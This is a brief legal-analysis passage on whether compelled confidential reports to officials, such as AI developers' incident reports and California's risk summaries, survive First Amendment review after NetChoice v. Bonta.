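The First Amendment still applies to reports that companies send to officials in confidence. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the state would have kept them confidential. The court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because companies had to form and express an opinion on what was harmful.

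Confidentiality weakens some objections. A developer that reports only to a state office reveals nothing to its rivals, so a trade-secret claim is harder to make. The developer also doesn't have to repeat the state's message to its customers. But the state can no longer argue that it is informing buyers, and has to show that officials need the information. That should be easy for incident reports, which can help officials respond to an emergency. It is harder for California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, which consist largely of the developer's own judgments and go to an office with no power to act on them.
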